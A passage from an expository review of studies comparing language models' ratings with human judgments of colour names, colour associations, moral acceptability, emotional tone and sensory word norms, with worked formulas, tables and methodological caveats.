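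To compare two sets of answers, the researchers took every pair of samples and checked whether both sets put the pair under one name or both put it under different names. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, R. Because even random groupings agree on many pairs, they adjusted it:

adjusted index = (R − R_random) / (1 − R_random)

If two groupings agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 60% by chance, the adjusted index is .5. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0.

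In English, GPT-3 scored .39, GPT-3.5 scored .50 and GPT-4 scored .59 against the human answers. Two earlier laboratory experiments with people scored .73 and .75 against the same answers, even though their participants used different lists of names or none. GPT-4's most visible error was overusing turquoise, which was its main choice for 46 samples but people's main choice for only 15. In Russian, the three models scored .35, .50 and .54.

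Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*sinij*) and lighter blue (*goluboj*). GPT-4 used both words but put the boundary between them in a different place than Russian speakers did. It called 18 samples *sinij* and 33 *goluboj*, compared with 29 and 26 for the speakers. The samples' hex codes were the same in both languages, so they alone cannot have determined the answers. GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction without any training on images.

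When the researchers gave GPT-4 the colours as CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, its similarity ratings still matched people's and still produced the colour wheel, but its naming got worse. They suggest that this is because hex codes are so common on web pages. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can compare two sets of coordinates by subtraction, but to name a colour it needs text in which names appear with those particular coordinates. If so, some of its success on similarity is due to arithmetic.

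*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested colour naming in 39 newer models, giving each the same 330 colour samples and 14 English names to choose from. Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to the naming pattern of English speakers, but many models did badly, and some produced no coherent categories. Llama 3.3 fell well short despite having 70 billion parameters. Olmo 2, a fully open model, divided the colours more like Mayoruna, an Amazonian language, than like English. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which recovered human-like arrangements of colours from earlier language models.

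Showing the models coloured squares instead of numbers helped some of the smaller ones but not the larger ones. Even when a model works from images, its language component affects how it names colours. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that changing the size of the language model, while keeping the image-processing part the same, changed which colour names the model used.

Olmo's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could track how its colour naming developed. It improved only slightly over trillions of words of ordinary text, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage that used selected, higher-quality text and examples of following instructions. The model may have learned about colour at that point, or it may only have learned to answer the question. The wording of the question mattered, because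 putting "rgb=" in front of the numbers could improve the answers.

In another experiment, they used stimuli that hardly anyone writes about, circles that differ in size and in the angle of a line inside them. They gave Gemini invented labels for some of the circles, had it label the rest, and used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. This procedure had produced orderly, human-like categories for colours given as numbers, but Gemini struggled with circles given as pairs of numbers, and the researchers had to switch to pictures. They think that probably no text online connects such numbers with how the circles look. This was a preliminary test of one model, but it fits the idea that a numerical code only helps if people have written about what it stands for.

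### What colours bring to mind

People also associate colours with concepts, and no formula for colour differences can predict those associations. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, asked GPT-4 how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice", and compared its answers with ratings from 720 people. The average correlation was .67, or .69 when they averaged ten ratings per item. Across concepts, the correlation ranged from .08 to .93. The reliability of the human ratings averaged .93, which implies a maximum correlation of about .96, so noise in those ratings explains little of the shortfall.

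GPT-4 did better on concepts that people link strongly with a few colours than on concepts whose associations are spread over many. People also agreed with one another somewhat less about the second kind. Once Mukherjee and colleagues took into account how specific a concept's colours were, its abstractness made no reliable difference to how well GPT-4 did.

Invented words are a harder case, since a model cannot have read which colours people associate with them. *Statistical or embodied* compared the colours that GPT, colour-seeing adults and colour-blind adults associated with new words and abstract concepts. Stanford (2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5 and gives "gricker" as an example of a new word. The two groups of people gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent across attempts but differed considerably from those of both groups. This suggests that people with limited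 colour vision can still acquire the usual associations, and that GPT-3.5 had not acquired them from text, though a newer model might do better.

None of these experiments asked people which colours or sounds they like. The closest is a Japanese survey in which some of the possible answers were words for feelings. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) used answers from 12,369 people. For each of 17 colours, people chose the word that fitted best from ten options in each of eight categories, such as taste, emotion and landscape. A model scored a hit when it chose the word most people had chosen, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

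GPT-4o had a median accuracy of about 50% when it saw the colours and about 40% when it received them as numbers. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were close to chance. There was often no dominant human answer. Fukushima and colleagues report a median entropy of 1.9 for the human answers, which measures how widely they were spread. With ten options, entropy can be that high only if fewer than half of the people chose the most popular word. A typical Japanese participant would therefore often have chosen a less popular word, and GPT-4o may have done at least as well as one.

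GPT-4o's performance depended on the category. For tastes, it scored above 70% when shown the colours, and like most people it linked red with "spicy" and yellow with "sour". The models had more difficulty with emotions. People most often chose "sad" for blue, but no model did, and several preferred "calm" or "excited". For black, people most often chose "anxious", while the models tended to choose "lonely".

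The researchers also used the answers to measure how similar the colours were, treating two colours as similar if they were given similar words. For one version of GPT-4, these similarities correlated at .73 with those derived from people's answers. The GPT-4 versions before GPT-4o reproduced much of the pattern of similarities even though they chose people's favourite word only about 20% of the time.

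## Moral acceptability and emotional tone

Morality meets most of the conditions for learning from text at least as well as colour does. People argue about right and wrong in words, and teach it to children through rules, stories and scolding. Courts publish verdicts with reasons. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe something they have done and strangers judge whether they were wrong. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, counted 22,451 such posts in the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies that gave a verdict and a reason. A model trained on Reddit therefore gets a huge collection of descriptions of acts with moral judgments attached.

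The experiments also suit a text-trained model because people and models usually read the same sentence, whereas a taste would have to be described in words, which would lose information. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) add in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that moral judgments depend heavily on features that may be easy for a model to detect, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or harmed a vulnerable victim.

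### A correlation of .95

Dillion and colleagues took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, with acts such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave GPT-3.5 sixteen rated examples and had it rate the rest from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at .95 with the human averages. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites earlier work by Schramowski and colleagues, who found that language models contain human-like moral biases reflecting existing social norms. Those older models had reached a correlation of .79 on the coarser question of whether people would call an act immoral at all.

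One of the five papers recorded its raters' age and gender, and GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above .93 with every group's average ratings. A single set of ratings can correlate that highly with every group only if the groups largely agree with one another, so the result depends as much on the scenarios as on the model's ability to match different groups.

GPT-3.5's moral ratings matched people's less closely where intuitions compete. People rated it wrong for coaches to root for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote" and recommended that researchers adjust their expectations only slightly based on a model's answers.

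Philosophers still objected to replacing human participants with models. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) imagine a model giving a surprising answer to a new scenario. Either people really would judge the scenario that way, or the model has reacted to some irrelevant detail, and researchers can only find out by asking people. So a model's most interesting answers are also its least trustworthy. This is a good argument against replacing volunteers, though it leaves open how often a model would be right.

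### A few changed words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the .95 depended on scenarios whose wording was common in the training text. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that each sentence looked almost the same but meant something different. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: another version of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, which is that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

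These are five of the 30 pairs, with average ratings before and after the change:

| Act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free prisoners | wrongfully → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door in someone's face | elderly neighbour → elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
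| Setting traps to kill animals | stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying from a classmate | answer sheet → notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

On the original sentences, the four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99. On the altered sentences, the correlations were .46 for GPT-3.5, .53 for GPT-4o-mini, .61 for Centaur and .64 for Llama. The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Llama's by 1.18.

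Human ratings of the original sentences correlated at .54 with human ratings of the altered ones. Reusing the original ratings would therefore have predicted the new ones about as well as GPT-4o-mini did, and better than GPT-3.5. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the models' errors, since roughly 190 people rated each version and the published averages and spreads imply a human ceiling of about .99 for the altered sentences.

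The near-perfect correlations on the original sentences should also be treated with some caution, because the human averages fall into two separate groups, from −3.5 to −1.9 for the bad acts and from 2.4 to 3.4 for the good ones. A program that scored every good act 1 and every bad act −1 would correlate at .99 with these averages. A model can therefore achieve an almost perfect correlation on these 30 items without rating shaking a baby as worse than whipping a pony. The full set of 464 also includes milder acts, so the same may not hold there, but any set that mixes rescues with assaults will produce a high correlation fairly easily.

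Defenders of the models can reply that Schröder and colleagues wrote the changes to expose models' errors, so the drop does not estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions. Some of the altered sentences are bizarre (one has a person painting a neighbour's dog), and people disagreed more about them. A reader might reasonably take "shave" for a typing error, although the instructions warned that odd words were intentional. The four models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. The two Llama-based models' ratings also shifted in response to many of the changes. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between their ratings of the original and altered sentences was not reliably different from people's.

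These replies narrow the finding, but it still holds. A model that rates freeing rightly convicted prisoners at 3.81 has missed a word that reverses the sentence's point, and nobody would have noticed this error from the .99 figure.

### Memorised items and familiar acts

The rewording result fits two explanations. The models may have memorised published scenarios with their ratings, or they may have learned the usual verdict on familiar acts, such as campaigning for prisoners, and applied it without taking full account of the wording.

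The first explanation, memorisation, is hard to defend as a full account. Dillion and colleagues checked for memorised items. Russo and colleagues went further by using forum posts written after the training cut-off of the GPT models they tested. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon, asked it three times whether the retelling came from r/AmITheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised. Models still matched people well on the dilemmas where nearly all commenters agreed. In a different field, TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of 600 people's answers to new personality questions before anyone had answered them.

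The second explanation is more plausible, at least for the models that Schröder and colleagues tested. Models do learn from text how people judge familiar kinds of acts, and their verdicts on those acts will be right most of the time. They fail when a small detail matters more than the general theme. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether models match human verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios. Such tests will tend to miss failures caused by small details.

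### Too extreme, and too few distinct ratings

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two models. The ratings came from 940 people, and the models were GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. The correlations were again high, but ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate moral and neutral acts as better than people did, and immoral acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

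This is a failure of calibration, and it also appears in the data from Schröder and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini's rating was further from zero than the human average for 29 of the 30 original sentences. The model rated 26 of them above 3.5 or below −3.5, but no human average was outside that range.

Part of the gap arises because the human score is an average, while the model's score is closer to a typical answer. Suppose ten people rate a politician who spends public money on his own house. Six answer −4, two answer −3, one answers −1 and one answers 0. The average is −3.1, but the most common answer is −4. A model that gives the most common answer will be too extreme for almost every act that people feel strongly about, because the scale stops at −4 and anyone who disagrees pulls the average towards the middle. Comparing the number of distinct scores has a similar weakness, because an average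 over hundreds of people can take almost any value, whereas a single answer from a model is usually a round number. Weighting each possible answer by its probability, as Mangiaterra and colleagues did for metaphors, would give finer ratings.

A researcher who has human ratings for a few dozen acts can also correct a constant exaggeration by fitting a line:

predicted human rating = a + b × model rating

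If a is 0 and b is 0.75, the formula turns a model rating of −4 into −3. But no such formula can separate two acts that the model scored the same, and Grizzard's team found that ChatGPT gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. So the formula can correct part of the model's exaggeration, but it can't recover the information lost when different acts get the same score. That loss matters most to someone who wants to know whether a small lie is worse than a broken promise.

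### Changing the context and adding a second act

Everyday moral questions usually involve more detail than a one-sentence description of an act. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started from dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. They gave these to 22 models and measured how much each variation raised the probability of choosing to break the rule.

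Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted in the same direction. The variations were short additions to otherwise unchanged text, so the models' shifts are evidence against the strongest reading of the rewording study, that models respond only to how similar the wording is.

People's judgments shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less for vivid suffering (10.5) and least for stated benefits (8.3), whereas most models shifted most for stated benefits. One possible reason is that writers spell out consequences when they argue but often leave their attachment to family unstated, though the study did not test this.

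Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model could agree with people on the basic dilemmas without changing its judgments on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the basic versions, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only .28 to .50, depending on the variation. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35% of the basic versions but had correlations of .52 and .61 for two of the variations. These correlations are unreliable. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 judged each version, and chance alone would typically move the measured shift for a single dilemma by about 12 points. That is as large as the average shift, so even a perfect model could not have correlated very highly with the human data.

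Combining acts raises a related problem. If a friend has lied once and helped many times, a model has to weigh the lie against the help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten leading models which of two people was morally better. In some comparisons each person had done one act, and in others each had done two. They turned the 29,134 choices into Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players, in which the winner of each comparison gains points from the loser. A lead of D points implies that the higher-rated option should win with probability

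1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The sum of the ratings for two single acts explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people who had done both, so the models mostly added the acts up. But their ratings also included a bonus for extreme virtue. A person with one heroic act and one minor wrong was rated 35 points higher, on average, than a person with two minor virtues, even though the sums for the single acts were almost equal. This bonus was positive in all ten models but small, since 35 points corresponds to winning about 55% of the time by the formula.

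Twenty-five participants also judged ten selected pairs of people. When one person's acts were clearly better in total, 91% of the participants' choices matched the models' ranking. When the totals were nearly equal and only the bonus for extreme virtue separated the two, 62% matched. The models' rankings correctly predicted the majority choice on all ten pairs. But participants were split on the close pairs, while all ten models ranked them the same way. The comparison is slightly unfair, because each model's ranking summarises many choices and each participant chose only once per pair. Even so, a researcher who used the agreement among the ten models to estimate agreement among people would badly overestimate it.

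### Good deeds, good grammar and good watches

People call deeds, sentences and possessions "good", so a model that learns from text might blur these kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They wrote four versions of each sentence, with progressively more grammatical errors. Separate groups of people rated how moral the acts were and how grammatical the sentences were, from −10 to 10. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of .05), so people could evidently rate a sentence as grammatical even when it described a terrible act.

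The models' moral ratings correlated with people's at between .91 and .99, and grammatical errors barely affected them. Some of the test sentences contained several spelling and grammar mistakes, so this also shows that models can handle changes in wording that preserve meaning. The models' grammar ratings, however, correlated with people's moral ratings as well as their grammar ratings. For the largest version of Gemma 3, the correlations were .80 with people's grammar ratings and .40 with their moral ratings. For a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, they were .48 and .37. When rating grammar, a small Qwen model gave −3.77 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

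The large closed models didn't make this mistake, and even the small GPT-5.4 nano largely avoided it. Its grammar ratings correlated at .96 with people's grammar ratings and at .09 with their moral ratings. It did worse in a second test, where each sentence mentioned an object of known price, such as a watch on the nurse's wrist. Its ratings of economic value correlated at .61 with the price and at .46 with how moral the act was. This result is harder to interpret than the grammar result because the models had to rate the economic value of a sentence, and a person might also have counted the value of the act itself. No people did the same task for comparison.

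To find out where the confusion came from, Cho and colleagues looked at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes while it reads. They averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good acts, subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad acts, and so obtained a direction, v, that stands for moral goodness inside the model. As a check, they confirmed that positions along v tracked the human ratings of Dillion's 464 scenarios. Then they flipped each activation x along that direction while the model was rating:

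x′ = x − 2(x · v)v

Here v has length 1, and x · v measures how far x points along v. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), flipping the moral part gives (−3, 4) and leaves the rest unchanged. In the small Qwen model, the flip made moral ratings worse, as expected, but improved the ratings of grammar and price. At best, the correlation with price rose from .20 to .55. Something about morality had apparently been interfering with the other two judgments. Removing the moral part instead of flipping it did not give reliable results, which is one reason for caution.

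The same overlap appeared in base models, so it seems to come from text and not from human feedback. Cho and colleagues suspect that it arises because "good" and similar words have many meanings. If they are right, models learn moral judgments from text so thoroughly that these can displace other evaluations that writers express less explicitly. A high score on moral ratings would then be poor evidence that a model can rate anything else.

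### Pleasantness and arousal

Pleasantness, or valence, is closer to felt experience than a moral verdict is. Psychologists usually measure it together with arousal, which runs from calm to excited. A funeral and a riot may be equally unpleasant, but the riot is more arousing. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had five models rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. They ran each model 20 times to simulate 20 participants, and told it to use the full range of the scale.

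For words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at .90 for valence and .79 for arousal. For ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, the correlations were between .89 and .93. For one collection of pictures, the correlations were .89 for valence and .81 for arousal. Correlations were lowest overall for arousal, ranging from .59 to .81 across the models and collections. The results for words are better evidence of what can be learned from text, since GPT-4o took the pictures as input. But the main word list dates from 1999 and is public, so a model may have been trained on its ratings.

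Valence is among the best predicted of all ratings, even though people feel emotions in their bodies. Valence ratings record only which things people find pleasant, and writing is full of clues to that. People write "lovely" near "garden" and "horrible" near "accident". A model can learn from these habits that fear is unpleasant without learning what fear does to the body. The Italian word embeddings described earlier did poorly at matching where in the body people feel each emotion.

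Arousal may be harder to infer from vocabulary, since English has many more everyday words for good and bad than for stirring and calming. People may also agree less about arousal, which would lower the ceiling on prediction accuracy, but Ogg and colleagues report no ceilings. Some of the success on arousal may come from valence. People rate very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures as more exciting than neutral ones, and GPT-4o's ratings followed the same pattern. A program could therefore predict some of the arousal ratings using only the distance of each picture's pleasantness rating from the middle of the scale.

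In every comparison, the 20 runs of a model differed less from one another than people did, even though the researchers set the temperature to 1, which adds considerable randomness to the answers.

### Whose verdicts a model gives

The same lack of variety matters more for morality, where disagreement is often the whole point of asking. Russo and colleagues measured it on 1,618 of the forum dilemmas, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers:

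gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model runs answering "acceptable"|

If 60% of people find an act acceptable and a model classifies it as acceptable 95% of the time, the gap is .35. The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of .25, and Claude models averaged .28. Pooling the answers of all ten models gave a slightly smaller average gap of .22.

The models had learned which way the majority leans, but very little about how large the majority is. They did well where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were evenly divided, the gap rose to about .34 for the GPT models and .30 for the panel, because even the best models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". Some of that gap is unavoidable, since two groups of 32 people drawn from the same population would differ by about .10 on average on an evenly divided dilemma. A program that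 reported an even split for every dilemma would also have an average gap of about .25, because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly from full disagreement to full consensus. It would be nearly perfect on the divided dilemmas and far off on the clear ones, the opposite of the models' pattern.

The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. Each side's ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine groups were in both top tens, so the models had picked up the community's main values but relied on them much more heavily than people did. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

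Alignment improved by 64.3% when the researchers gave the model a set of values to judge from, drawn from the values that people actually mention on each topic. Telling the model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender did not help. So the models have learned the minority views, but a plain question doesn't bring them out. The method needs existing human answers on the topic, which limits its use for prediction.

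Models show the same confidence in other hard choices. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study in which models had to decide which of several patients should receive the only available kidney. They weighed the patients' attributes very differently from people in earlier studies and were much less indecisive. *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026) reports that chatbots came closer to human judgments on the legal question of what a reasonable person would do, which arises in contract and accident cases, though with some worrying trends. Lawyers and judges have written about what counts as reasonable for centuries, whereas ordinary people seldom write about allocating kidneys, so this difference is at least what one would expect if models depend on text.

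Models also represent the majority view in some populations better than in others. Dillion and colleagues expected models to do best on English speakers in Western countries, and not to capture people such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture is absent from the training text. They note that even within the United States, most models fail to reflect people over 65 and the highly religious. UMass Amherst (2026) describes a newer study that tested GPT models across many countries. The models portrayed nations that are less Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic as less morally concerned than they are. This is worse than a lack of information about a country, because the models err in a consistent direction and a reader could easily mistake the error for a finding about the country's people.

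Moral opinion also changes over time. Harding and colleagues point to American attitudes towards gay rights, which shifted rapidly in the 2000s. A model trained on text up to a certain date can at best reproduce the average opinion in that text, and older writing may still influence its judgments long after people have changed their minds. The smell of a rose and the pitch of middle C don't change in this way, so in this respect morality is harder to learn from text than sensory qualities are.

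## Ratings of how words relate to the senses and the body

The experiments on pitch, colour and morality used different stimuli, raters and models, so the correlations of .92 for pitch and .95 for moral scenarios don't show which is easier to learn from text. Ratings of single words can be compared more directly, because one model can rate the same word for how pleasant it is, how much it relates to tasting and how much it involves the legs. Xu and colleagues collected such ratings for about 4,442 English words on 18 scales.

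Seven of the scales come from the Glasgow Norms: valence, arousal, dominance (how much in control a word makes someone feel), size, association with men or women, concreteness, and imageability (how easy the word's meaning is to picture). The other eleven come from the Lancaster Norms and cover six senses and five parts of the body: the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head. The models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and each rated the words in four rounds.

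Xu and colleagues averaged each model's ratings across rounds and correlated them with the human averages. Most correlations for the Glasgow scales were above .50, and those for the senses and body parts were significantly lower for all four models. The two groups overlapped, though. GPT-4's correlations were .93 for valence and for concreteness, but its .64 for arousal and .63 for dominance were below its .76 for touch and .66 for the hands and arms.

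Some of the low figures may come from trouble with the task. PaLM returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the words. Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from .66 to .15 when the researchers repeated the test with a different published set of human ratings.

### Comparing a model with one person

Averages don't show how much people differ, so Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. For each scale, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words, then correlated the ratings from each run of a model with each person's ratings. If a model's correlations with people were not reliably lower than people's correlations with each other, they counted this as no evidence that the model fell short.

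On the Glasgow scales, the models had no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons (seven scales times four models). On the Lancaster scales, they had none in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for the body parts. All six of these Lancaster results came from GPT-4, which also had no shortfall on any Glasgow scale.

Xu and colleagues report the size of each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. If pairs of people correlate at .60 on average, a model correlates with people at .50, and the spread is .10, then d is 1. For taste, d was 0.05 for GPT-4, 2.79 for GPT-3.5 and 5.46 for PaLM. For valence, d was negative for all four models, meaning that each model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other.

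Matching a single person is a low standard, so a model that falls far short of it is missing much of what people have in common. Meeting the standard proves less, because the benchmark for each sense rests on only 105 pairs of people and small shortfalls could go unnoticed.

GPT-4 did worst on hearing, with a d of 1.11, compared with 0.30 for smell. This counts against the idea that codability determines which senses a model can learn about, since English has far more everyday words for sounds than for smells. Part of the reason may be that people agree more about hearing, which gives the model a higher standard to meet.

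### How the words are arranged

Correlating one scale at a time does not show how the scales combine. For example, ratings of taste and appearance together place "pasta" near "noodles" and away from "roses". Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as a point in space, measured the distance between every pair of points, and correlated a model's distances with each person's.

Suppose a person rates pasta 5 for taste and 3 for smell, noodles 5 and 2, and roses 0 and 4. The distance between two words is the square root of the summed squared differences in their ratings, so pasta is 1.0 from noodles and 5.1 from roses, and noodles are 5.4 from roses. If a model rates pasta 4 and 4, noodles 3 and 1, and roses 1 and 4, the distances, in the same order, are 3.2, 3.0 and 3.6. The model's ratings place pasta slightly closer to roses than to noodles, and the Spearman correlation between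 the two sets of distances is .5.

For the two GPT models, this kind of agreement with people was only about .02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales (d = −0.13), but about .21 lower for the body parts (d = −1.87). For the two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, it was more than .20 lower for the senses and for the body parts. The finding that models arrange words badly by sense therefore comes almost entirely from the Google models, while the finding about body parts holds for both companies' models. These comparisons use raw correlations, so if people agree less about body parts than about valence, that would explain some of the difference.

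Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why ratings of how words relate to body parts are harder to learn from text. People may write about movements less often, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much of the gap is noise

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, measured how well people agree about each sense. They computed split-half correlations for 3,611 of the Lancaster words, averaging over 1,000 random splits of the raters into two groups of ten. The table adds human ceilings calculated from these correlations with the Spearman–Brown formula. The ceilings are approximate because all the correlations are Spearman.

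| Sense | Split-half correlation | Human ceiling | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | .78 | .94 | .54 | .71 | .69 |
| Touch | .76 | .93 | −.10 | .70 | .60 |
| Interoception | .71 | .91 | .55 | .66 | .73 |
| Vision | .70 | .91 | .36 | .69 | .44 |
| Smell | .56 | .85 | .26 | .57 | .58 |
| Taste | .47 | .80 | .39 | .47 | .48 |

GPT-4 correlates with the human averages on taste, smell and vision about as well as one group of ten people does with another. It reaches about three quarters of the ceiling for hearing, touch and vision, two thirds for smell and just under 60% for taste. Noise explains part of the poor result for taste, but taste is still the worst of the six after allowing for noise.

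The results also depend on which correlation is used. Most words have almost nothing to do with tasting, so most of the human ratings are close to zero, and the order among them is largely accidental. A Spearman correlation gives that order as much weight as the difference between "lemon" and "table". *Psycholinguistic Word Features* reports that the Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to the few high ratings, was considerably higher for taste and smell. Xu's group and Lee's group both used Spearman.

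Some models made gross errors. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste on average, and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 rated it 0.01. Ratings were also poorly calibrated. In Lee's data, GPT-3.5's ratings for touch averaged 3.97, while people's averaged 1.21. GPT-4o rated "teatime" 4.4 for taste, while people rated it 2.67.

### Newer models

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open-weight models. The ratings covered more than 100,000 words and 14 published norms, including valence, arousal, humour and five senses, but not interoception or the body parts. Averaged over the 14 norms, the models' correlations with people ranged from .48 to .67. Newer models are therefore still well short of perfect agreement, but these averages combine very different scales and don't show where the shortfall lies.

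The study says more about how far models agree with one another. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the word + the model's general leaning + the model's particular view of the word + noise

Differences between models in how they rated particular words accounted for 4.8% of the variance for valence, 9.7% for taste and 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. So models differ little in which words they rate as pleasant, and they differ less on taste than on the other four senses. Their taste ratings could still be wrong, because models that learn from similar text can make the same mistakes.

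*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models how strongly they relate each of 751 nouns to 14 things, including colour, taste or smell, emotion, morality and self-motion. The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of .76 with people's ratings.

The paper gives two ceilings for this figure, .89 in the main text and .78 in an appendix. The appendix defines .78 as the correlation to expect between two panels of people. A noise-free predictor could reach roughly the square root of that, .88, which is close to the figure in the main text. On this reading, the best model gets about 86% of the way to the ceiling and explains about three quarters of the explainable variance, although the appendix describes the best models as "essentially at the human ceiling".

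The results by type of scale differ a lot from those of Xu and colleagues:

| Model | Five sensory scales | Self-motion | Emotion, morality and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .84 | .58 | .79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .88 | .12 | .75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .73 | .50 | .75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.16 | .53 | .74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .33 | .69 | .76 |
| Qwen3 8B | .81 | .38 | .72 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | .30 | .56 | .69 |

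The leading models now match human ratings better on the senses than on emotion, so the sensory gap of 2023 was not a permanent limit. However, part of the .88 correlation may be easy to achieve. The nouns range from abstract to concrete, so a model that could only tell abstract words like "theory" from concrete ones like "table" would correctly answer most questions about colour, touch and shape. People also agree especially well about visual form, which raises the highest correlation a model can reach.

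Movement is still a weak point, but a lack of information probably doesn't explain all of the weakness. Gemma 3 12B scored .69 on self-motion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model from the same company, scored .12. Gemini presumably has at least as much information about movement. Its low score may come from a different interpretation of the question. Only one scale measures movement, so a single misinterpretation is enough to ruin the score.

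### Knowing a dimension and using it unasked

A question asking how strongly "art" relates to emotion already mentions emotion, so the model only has to recognise the connection. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models produce without such a cue. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a concert and creativity.

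A smaller model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. A word's profile is the share of its answers in each category. If people list 20 properties for a word and 8 are feelings, the share of feelings is .40. Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, separately for each category, and averaged the four correlations.

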